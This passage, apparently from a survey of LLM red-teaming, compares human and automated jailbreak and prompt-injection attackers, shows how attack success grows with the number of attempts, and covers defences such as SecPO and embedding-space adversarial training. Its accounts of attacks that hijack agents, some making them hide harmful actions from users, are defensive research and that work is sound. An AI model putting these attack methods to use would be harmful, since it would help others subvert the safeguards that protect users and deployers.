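| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, because Li and colleagues could not run all six attacks on a closed system. They summarize the experiment by saying that human red teamers had success rates of over 70% against defenses with single-digit rates under automated attack. That summary fits latent adversarial training and CYGNET best, since Circuit Breakers held up better against human red teamers and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks.

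The automated tests also ranked the defenses wrongly. CYGNET looked safer than Circuit Breakers against automated attacks but failed more often against people. A developer choosing between the two on the automated results would have picked CYGNET. The developer's regret, in the sense used in the previous section, would have been the resulting increase of about 19 percentage points in the success rate of human attackers.

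The human red teamers' success may reflect their larger strategy set as well as their ingenuity. They could lead the model toward a harmful answer over several messages, and 91.6% of their successes took more than one turn. One-turn successes amount to about 6% of all requests across the four defenses. That figure underestimates what people can do in a single message, since nobody asked them to try. Li and colleagues suggested restricting people to one turn in a future experiment and warned against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison.

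Other experiments help to separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of human attackers. Extra turns help automated attackers too. Liu and colleagues' trained defender, for example, failed far more often against the automated multi-turn attack X-Teaming than against PAIR. Human attackers also did well without extra turns in Nasr and colleagues' competition, where each attack was a single piece of injected text.

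Circuit Breakers provides the most useful comparison because both teams attacked it with HarmBench requests. In 2024, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of the requests. In 2025, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100%, without human attackers or long conversations. The teams used different judges and setups, and the later attacker had a description of the defense. Still, the difference is so large that much of the human advantage in 2024 probably came from the weakness of the automated attacks.

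### When people use scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) also found that automation did well. The study analyzed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025 by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to extract secrets from language models or otherwise make them misbehave. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

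"Automated" here means that a person wrote or ran a script, so the study compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. Only about 5% of user-challenge pairs involved any automation. The people who used scripts may well have been more skilled or more determined than the rest, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

The comparison between automated and manual sessions also mixes automation with persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. One script failed 613 times before obtaining the protected data, long after most people would have given up. Persistence also affected the labels, because Mulla and colleagues began by treating sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. Somebody who tried three prompts and left would therefore usually count as a manual failure.

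Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this too is partly selection, because people don't tend to automate a challenge that takes two minutes. They recommend that people devise strategies and use scripts to explore the variations. Users who combined manual and automated sessions did worse than those who used only scripts (63.1% compared with 76.9%), but they may have turned to scripts on challenges they had already failed to solve by hand.

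### Public competitions

NIST recommends red-teaming competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. The largest have taken place on the Gray Swan Arena, a website run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which contestants competed for money to make AI agents break their deployers' rules. Andy Zou, one of the organizers, said in a talk called *Current State of AI Agent Security* that there were more than 2 million chats and 60,000 violations in a month. The success rate was therefore only about 3%, but contestants got every agent to break the rules at least once.

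A later competition on the same site dealt only with prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 464 people a choice of 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios they also had to make the agent hide that action from the user. Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

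Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates again understate what the contestants could do as a group. They found at least one successful attack against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results. Every exploratory message counted as an attempt, even if a contestant sent it only to learn how the agent behaved.

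A few contestants produced much of the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the most versatile family, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while attacks that beat the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A simulated attacker that matched the average contestant would therefore miss the attacks that work across the most scenarios and models.

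Cost, like skill and effort, is hard to equalize. The prompt injection competition offered $40,000 in prizes, on top of the cost of running it. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) spent $116 and about 15 hours on a coding agent that rewrote its own jailbreak program. On models the agent had not practiced on, the resulting prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best of several established collections. The prize money would have paid for about 345 such runs. They did not compare the agent with people, and jailbreaking is a different task from hijacking agents, but equalizing spending would favor automation more than equalizing the number of attempts.

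### GPT-Red and the 2026 comparisons

In 2024, OpenAI said that automated red teamers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that didn't work. By July 2026, it had an LLM attacker that it considered better than people at finding prompt injections.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. The resulting attacker, also called GPT-Red, can try a draft on its target, inspect what the target does and revise the attack before submitting it.

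To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, removed the human-written attacks and had language models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it on the target did about as well as people. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

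The 13% is hard to reconcile with the competition's results. Contestants broke even the most robust model, Opus 4.5, in 35% of its scenarios, so as a group they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average ASR, and 13% is more plausible as the success rate of a typical human attack than as the share of scenarios that people could break. OpenAI also used its own copy of the competition, which may have differed in ways that affected the figure.

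If 13% is an average, OpenAI scored people differently from Nasr and colleagues, who counted a scenario as a human success if anyone succeeded. People scored 100% on the 29 shared scenarios by that measure. In OpenAI's comparison, weaker contestants' failures would lower the human score. GPT-Red is probably better than most contestants at this task. It may be better than all of them, but the difference between 84% and 13% does not establish that.

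GPT-Red also had more information than a contestant. Its testing tool can return the target's full record of actions, its token probabilities and feedback from judges. Giving a simulated attacker this information is sensible, but it makes the comparison with people less direct. GPT-Red keeps some of its advantage with less access. After practicing on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

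OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. None of the competition's stored human attacks worked on the new model, except one that the judge had graded wrongly. GPT-Red's own success rate in the same scenarios fell below 4%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct chat attacks, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. People had written the human attacks for older models and had not adapted them to GPT-5.6. The failure of these attacks shows that the training carried over to attacks GPT-Red had not written, but it does not show that people who could study GPT-5.6 would also fail.

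### What people may still find

LLM attackers can find at least one of the best human strategies. In the prompt injection competition, the strategy with the highest success rate was to imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-Red found the same strategy independently during training. LLM attackers can also refine a promising idea persistently. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, described it in SiliconANGLE (2026) as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work."

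But OpenAI's comparison fixed the scenario, the attacker's goal and the place where the attack would appear, all of which real attackers choose. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never tried. They also gave it less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. Li and colleagues had found the largest human advantage in multi-turn jailbreaks, so the 2026 results leave open whether that advantage has disappeared.

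Developers continue to use both automated and human attackers. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an automated attacker that adapts to the model's behavior, then invited people to attack it in a one-week bug bounty. The prompt injection section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, although OpenAI has used human testers extensively elsewhere. VentureBeat reports more than 400 outside testers and 5,000 hours of red teaming for the original GPT-5. OpenAI says it will keep using people and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

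The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a similar combination. Reflection used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and scenarios from Gray Swan's human competition, which had run six times by then. Reflection also entered the model in a three-week public bug bounty for agents in realistic software.

Even a large number of failed human attacks is limited evidence of safety. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thought training against injections was making them much harder to carry out, but still advised against deploying an agent where one successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

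## Search budget: how many attempts the attacker gets

Self-RedTeam's simulated attacker makes one attempt at each seed prompt, while a real attacker can keep trying until something works or the provider closes the account. This difference can leave the simulated attacker badly misspecified even if both attackers use the same method.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

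$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the ASR is about 10% after 10 attempts, 91% after 240 and over 99.9% after 800. A developer who tested this defender with one attempt per goal would report an ASR of 1%, about 99 points below the ASR of an attacker with 800 attempts.

Real curves usually flatten well before that, because some goals are much harder than others. If $p$ is zero for half of the goals, the ASR can never pass 50%. Suppose $p$ is 2% for the other half, so the average is still 1%. After 10 attempts the ASR is 9.1%, almost the same as before, but after 240 it is 49.6% instead of 91%. The two defenders would be hard to distinguish in a test with ten attempts per goal.

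For a given average $p$, any variation in $p$ between goals lowers the ASR when the attacker gets more than one attempt. The attacker achieves the easy goals early, and their extra vulnerability doesn't help after that.

### Why repeated sampling slows down

In a Best-of-N attack, the attacker makes random changes to a prompt, such as altering the capitalization, until one of N versions works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $p$ varies between prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of prompts that survive then shrinks as a power of N:

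$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut the surviving share to a tenth of its value. If $p$ were the same for every prompt, the share would fall exponentially.

Feng and colleagues used this formula to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per prompt. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that puts each prompt's observed success rate into the formula for ASR@k. The simpler method underestimates the ASR because it assigns a success rate of zero to any prompt with no successes in the first 100 attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, random letter changes eventually succeeded on 92.6% of prompts, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the power law 89.4%.

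Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, explains the slow scaling with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes a trap by crossing an energy barrier. The chance of a jailbreak with prompt $b$ and random change $a$ is

$$p_{b,a} = e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T},$$

capped at 1. Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the prompt, $\eta_{b,a}$ is a further barrier that differs with each random change, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Averaging over the random changes gives each prompt an effective barrier $E_b$, with an average success rate of $e^{-E_b}$ per attempt.

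The barrier $E_b$ roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. An attacker with N attempts breaks most of the prompts whose barrier is below $\ln N$, so moving 2.3 further along the curve takes ten times as many attempts.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimated a mean barrier of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. With these values, about 1.2% of attempts succeed on the median prompt, and about 0.04% succeed on a prompt two standard deviations harder. The table compares the ASR that these values imply with the ASR if every prompt were as hard as the median.

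| Attempts | Every prompt at the median | With the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 23% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 93% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The spread helps an attacker with few attempts, who can break the easy prompts, but hinders one with many. Biroli concludes that a developer worried about very large budgets should prefer a few extremely high barriers to barriers of similar height, even though this leaves some prompts easier to break.

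Biroli disputes the fixed power law. In the trap model and in the data, the exponent grows with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli fitted the trap model and the Beta model to at most 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. The trap model's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta model's by 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. On the smaller Qwen model, the two estimates were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the dispute matters mainly for larger budgets.

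These experiments used open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of them added random noise to the token vectors instead of editing text. The main judge also counted far too many replies as harmful. When people checked a sample of the replies it had flagged for one model, they considered only 14% harmful. With a more accurate judge, the trap model's predictions still held, but up to 43 of the 400 prompts never produced a jailbreak. For those prompts, $p$ may be zero or merely tiny, since even 800 failures in a row show only that $p$ is probably below about 0.4%.

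Both models also assume that attempts are independent, so neither formula describes an LLM attacker such as PAIR. PAIR learns from each failure, so its later attempts may be better than its first.

### Queries, computing power and money

The amount of computation in one attempt depends on the type of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations that three kinds of attack require. At each step, GCG runs 128 candidate strings through the defender and computes gradients, while a template attack needs only a single reply. To succeed on half of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and templates 23 trillion.

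Increasing model size also raises the compute needed for some attacks more than others. Moving from the 0.5-billion-parameter version to the 7-billion one increased the compute for GCG 20-fold, but for templates only 2.8-fold. Much of GCG's increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. After ten steps, GCG's success rate had fallen from 99% to 73%, while the rate for templates had fallen only from 99% to 94%.

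He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, prefer to count calls to the target model. Every attack without access to the weights has to make these calls, providers limit them, and repeated harmful requests can get an account suspended. Outsiders can also count calls to a closed model, but they can only guess how much compute it uses.

He and colleagues gave eleven published attacks the same limit of 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests. The ranking depended on how many calls the attacks had made. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an LLM attacker that explores a branching tree of rewrites, had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). Against GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead after 100 calls (85.0% to 54.5%).

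A set of eight fixed templates did surprisingly well, succeeding on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models. Six of the seven more elaborate automated attacks had lower success rates, even with 100 calls. The exception, ReNeLLM, reached 98.7% with an average of only 3.9 calls to the target, but it also made many calls to its own attacker model. None of the LLM-driven attacks kept calls low for both the target and the attacker model. He and colleagues then combined techniques that need few calls into a new attack, which succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 within 20 calls.

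In a training game, the choice of unit matters because the simulated attacker and the real one face different limits. A developer can query its own model freely, but training repeats the attacker's search thousands of times, so computing time limits each search. A real attacker may have to ration queries to avoid detection, but can spend weeks preparing each one. Even if both attackers had the same number of queries, they could still differ in how much they prepare each one.

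### SecPO: training on the best of 240 attempts

The clearest test of a larger training budget is *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompt injection. It starts from Meta-SecAlign, which trains only on static injections and is one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues had broken. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, six static templates together succeeded on 1.8% of test examples. A genetic search of up to 800 attempts, similar to the one Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded on 89.1%.

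They changed both the simulated attacker and the training objective. The new attacker is a version of PAIR. For each of 19,157 training examples, it starts eight searches from different templates, tests the eight injections on the current defender, and has a judge score each reply from 1 to 10. It then revises all eight in each of 29 further rounds, for a total of 240 attempts per example. The defender trains on the highest-scoring injection, whether or not it succeeded.

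Each training example also has a good reply $y_w$, which carries out the user's task, and a bad reply $y_l$, which obeys the injection. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for making a model prefer one reply to another. Both DPO and the new method, SecPO, minimize

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

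where $\pi_\theta$ is the defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the undefended model, $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is 0.1. In DPO, $x$ is also the input with the injection. In SecPO, $x$ is the clean input.

The expression in the large brackets is a margin that measures how much more strongly the defender favors the good reply than the undefended model does. Training changes the defender a lot while the margin is small, and less as it grows. An undefended model often favors the bad reply when its input contains an injection, so under DPO the defender can reach a large margin just by favoring the bad reply less strongly. SecPO compares the defender with the undefended model's behavior when there is no injection, which is a much higher standard.

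For example, suppose an injection shifts the undefended model's log-odds by 50 toward the bad reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, the SecPO margin is 5 lower than the DPO margin. When the DPO margin reaches 5, DPO gives the example a weight of 0.7% in the next update, while SecPO, whose margin is zero, gives it 50%, about 75 times as much. The two methods give similar weights to examples on which the injection barely affected the undefended model.

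### Separating the attacker from the loss

Chen and colleagues tested each change on 1,024 examples with three attack methods kept out of training. Two of them, the genetic search and TAP, were searches of up to 800 attempts. The third, PISmith, was a language model trained with reinforcement learning against each defender separately. An attack counted as successful only if all nine votes from three judge models were that it had worked. The table gives the attack success rates.

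| Defender and attack | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger attacker, DPO | Stronger attacker, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, static | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, static | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
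| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, training against the stronger attacker lowered the genetic search's success rate by 60 points, and the new loss lowered it by another 17. On Qwen, the attacker lowered it by 33 points and the loss by another 48. The comparison always adds the attacker first, so it does not show how well a model trained with the new loss on static injections alone would withstand these searches.

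The static tests missed nearly all of this. They ranked Meta-SecAlign slightly ahead of the version with the stronger attacker and DPO, although that version was far more robust to every adaptive attack.

PISmith reports results for ten attempts per example, but this understates the attacker's budget because it leaves out training. The attacker trained for ten passes over 100 examples, with 15 attempts per example on each pass, so it made 15,000 attempts against the defender before the test began.

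The extra robustness came with little loss of ordinary performance. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, Llama averaged 46.9% before any training against injections and 47.5% after SecPO. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning throughout, and they assume that software marks untrusted text for the model.

### The cost of attacking during training

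At 240 attempts per example, 19,157 examples require about 4.6 million attempts, each of which calls the attacker, the defender and the judge. Training Llama took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. There were also fees for the commercial models used as attacker and judge.

Gradient attacks would not have used less compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest takes about one GPU-minute per example, or about 320 GPU-hours for the whole dataset. A quicker embedding-space attack did not help in their trials.

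Part of the search budget was probably wasted. The run had about 75 updates, and after the thirtieth the search rarely found an effective injection. The later attempts may have done little to improve the defender, and a stronger attacker might have found weaknesses that this one could no longer find.

A developer can also run the search once and reuse the results. The Qwen defenders in the table trained on injections that the search had optimized against Llama. This training took 7 hours on 8 GPUs and required no new attacks. Qwen ended up almost as robust to the genetic search as Llama with SecPO but much less robust with DPO, perhaps because the stored injections suited Qwen less well, although the two models also differ in other ways. The same injections also improved a separate training method, SecOPD, lowering the genetic search's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%.

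The robustness carried over to agents, even though the training data contained no agent tasks. On 80 combinations of task and injection from AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts succeeded on 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The attacker succeeded on 11.3% against GPT-5.5, a much larger model with its own defenses. SecPO's 8.8% represents only seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

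Those seven successes cost the attacker an average of $34.90 each, compared with $5.92 for successes against Meta-SecAlign. Neither average includes money spent on failed attacks. Queries only doubled, from 109 to 227, so counting queries alone would have understated the extra cost.

The median for the seven was 96 queries. If every attempt on every task had had the same small chance of success, the median would have been close to 400. The early successes suggest that a few tasks were much more vulnerable than the rest, or that the search stopped finding new kinds of attack. Either would slow the growth of the ASR beyond 800 attempts, but Chen and colleagues did not test larger budgets on these tasks.

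### How far a training budget stretches

Training against a modest number of attack attempts can protect a model against searches several times larger. SecPO's defenders trained on the best of 240 attempts and withstood most searches of 800. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that training on 20-token attack strings gave partial protection against 120-token strings.

But 240 is the budget for a single example. The defender learned from all 4.6 million attempts, and what it learned from one injection could help it resist others. An attacker with 800 attempts at one goal can learn only from those attempts, unless earlier attacks on the same model produced techniques it can reuse. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame depend even more on the defender learning across examples, since their attackers make only one or two attempts per seed.

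*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) varied both the attacker's and the defender's budgets, mainly with text classifiers such as spam filters. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. In each round of training, GCG attacked the current model, and the model then trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Howe and colleagues raised GCG's budget from 8 steps to 64 during training to keep the attacks effective as the model improved. This training also made models of every size more robust to GCG with 128 steps.

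The quality of the attacker mattered more than the number of attempts. Training against a simulated attacker that appended random tokens, with 1,024 to 2,048 tries per example, gave little protection against 128 steps of GCG. On small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer uses more compute for training. For every model size, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If attack compute grew with the square root of training compute, for example, the developer would have to quadruple training compute to double it. However, the attacker has to use that compute again for each input, whereas the developer trains the model only once.

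Size alone was an unreliable defense. On the spam task, one model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack when neither had been trained against attacks. With such training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though more computing power in total. The computing power needed for an attack also rose with model size, relative to what the developer needed for defense. Howe and colleagues suggest that for large enough models, attacking could take more computing power than defending. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested, and to hold for chatbots and agents, not just spam filters.

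## Discreteness: continuous perturbations and real text

GCG needs so many queries because text, unlike an image, cannot change a little at a time. Some developers avoid these queries by letting the simulated attacker alter the numbers inside the model instead of the words in the prompt. Training then takes much less compute, but the simulated attacker makes changes that are impossible for users and misses many of the changes they can make.

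### Searching over tokens and over embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often with 32,000 or more entries. It looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix to get the token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. All later calculations use these vectors.

Those calculations are smooth, so one backward pass through the network shows how to move every embedding to make a chosen reply more likely. An attacker who can edit embeddings follows that direction, as PGD does with pixels, but one who has to send text cannot, because almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide to which of these would work, because it describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a token is a large change.

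GCG (2023) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. At each step it estimates which tokens would most help produce the harmful reply, tries 512 single-token replacements from the shortlist, and keeps the best. In 2024, a training method called R2D2 put a GCG search inside the training loop. Even with shortcuts to reduce computation, it needed about 2,570 passes through the network for each attack.

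### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, cut this to 20 passes by attacking the embeddings. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always the same one-line apology. With the model's weights frozen, the attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, taking ten gradient steps to make $\hat y$ more likely. No $\delta_i$ may be longer than a radius $\varepsilon$, set at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding.

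The model then updates its weights to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y|x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u|x_u)\big],$$

where $x+\delta$ is the request with its altered embeddings and $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary exchange from a chat dataset. The first part makes the apology more likely under attack and the harmful reply less likely. The second part keeps the model useful. This is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. A variant, CAPO, replaces the ordinary chats with a preference loss that compares the attacked model with the original model's behavior on the unaltered request. SecPO later made the same choice for prompt injection.

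These models resisted text attacks that were absent from their training. With CAPO, the small model Phi-3-mini withstood GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 HarmBench requests in the test. The same fine-tuning without attacks during training made Gemma, another small model, no more robust. A single large attack step worked about as well as ten, unlike in Mądry and colleagues' image experiments. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation gives with only four data points, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

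### Latent adversarial training

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) attacks this vector rather than only the embedding. In the paper's jailbreak experiments on Llama 2 7B, the attacker added perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own size limit, and only at the token positions of the request.

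The attacker minimizes

$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply})-\log\big(1-P(\text{refusal})\big),$$

and the model trains on the same expression with the two replies swapped. A separate term preserves its behavior on ordinary chats, which the attacker never touches. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that attacks on deeper layers, which represent more abstract features, would help to remove the machinery behind harmful behavior instead of merely suppressing it.

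In their 2024 tests, training with both embedding and latent attacks reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. These rates depended heavily on the judge. With HarmBench's own judge, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0%. Li and colleagues' human red teamers still usually succeeded against latent adversarial training.

### Too strong and too weak at once

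If a request has 20 tokens and each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, an embedding-space attacker controls 81,920 numbers. Almost no combination of their values corresponds to text. So the simulated attacker is too strong in this respect, and the defender has to learn to resist inputs it will never receive.

The same attacker is too weak in another respect, because it stays close to the original wording. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens have equal length and lie at right angles, which is roughly typical of vectors with so many dimensions, the distance between them is 1.4 times their length. That is 14 times the largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues used in their main experiments, so the allowed region around a request may contain no other text. The attacker also cannot add tokens, whereas a user can put a story around a request.

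The simulated attacker and the real attacker each have strategies the other lacks. Dai and colleagues' bound assumes that the real attacker can use every strategy the simulated one can, so a developer could apply the bound only to the two strategy sets combined.

The small region leaves out changes in phrasing, and the models were sensitive to these. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, and training had partly taught the models to react to grammar. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 refused commands but often accepted the same requests phrased as polite questions. R2D2 refused even the harmless command "Tell me a story."

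### Why adversarial embeddings do not turn back into text

An attacker might try searching over embeddings, which takes less computing power, and then rounding the result to the nearest tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, with an attack intended to waste computing power. They optimized a single vector that, when placed before a math question, kept a model reasoning until it reached a limit of 4,000 tokens. The model reached the limit on all 50 test questions with the vector, compared with 2% without it.

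They then replaced the vector $v$ with the nearest real token,

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t}\lVert v-g(t)\rVert_2,$$

where $g(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$. The attack stopped working. Small movements of $v$ did little harm, but the nearest token was further away than the attack could tolerate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the vector tolerate rounding by adding random noise during the search, with a standard deviation up to ten times that of the numbers in the embedding table. The search still found vectors that worked, but they still failed after rounding. Zhang's team suspected that the search was drifting too far from any real token, so they also tried rounding every 300 steps. The attack's loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink as the search went on. Other measures of distance did no better.

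Their vector could move anywhere, while continuous adversarial training keeps perturbations small. Rounding would probably fail there for a simpler reason. The nearest token to a slightly altered embedding is usually the original token, so rounding would just return the original request. Neither failure proves that no text has the same effect, and GCG does find effective strings because it tests real tokens instead of rounding. But when rounding fails, a developer cannot easily read the attacks used in continuous training or try them on a finished product that accepts only text.

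### Starting from rewordings

*MIXAT* (2025) reverses the order by starting with real text and perturbing around it. In about half of the training batches, the simulated attacker takes a rewording of the harmful request that uses one of 40 persuasion strategies, a method called PAP, and then alters the embeddings of the rewording. In the other batches it alters the embeddings of the plain request. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings and $B$ is the set of small perturbations, the attacker's options on a reworded request are

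$$R(x)+B=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A simpler version, DualAT, trains on rewordings and on perturbed requests but never perturbs a rewording.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 HarmBench requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that can look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The two latent versions differ in how they preserve ordinary behavior.

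| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent, with chat examples | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Latent, with KL penalty | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
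| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on embeddings protected the model fairly well against GCG but left it open to rewordings, and training on rewordings did the reverse. Either method alone left at least two thirds of the requests open to some attack. Combining them reduced that share to less than a quarter. Training against AdvGame's attacker, which writes readable text, also left the defender weaker against GCG.

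Perturbing the rewordings themselves seems to help further, though the evidence is thinner. On Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on three fewer requests out of 40 with MixAT than with DualAT. On Llama 3 8B, the difference was five requests (25.0% compared with 37.5%). MixAT also answered more of the harmless XSTest requests on both models. Its advantage over CAT, which trains on embeddings alone, was much larger. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests with MixAT and on 82.5% with CAT.

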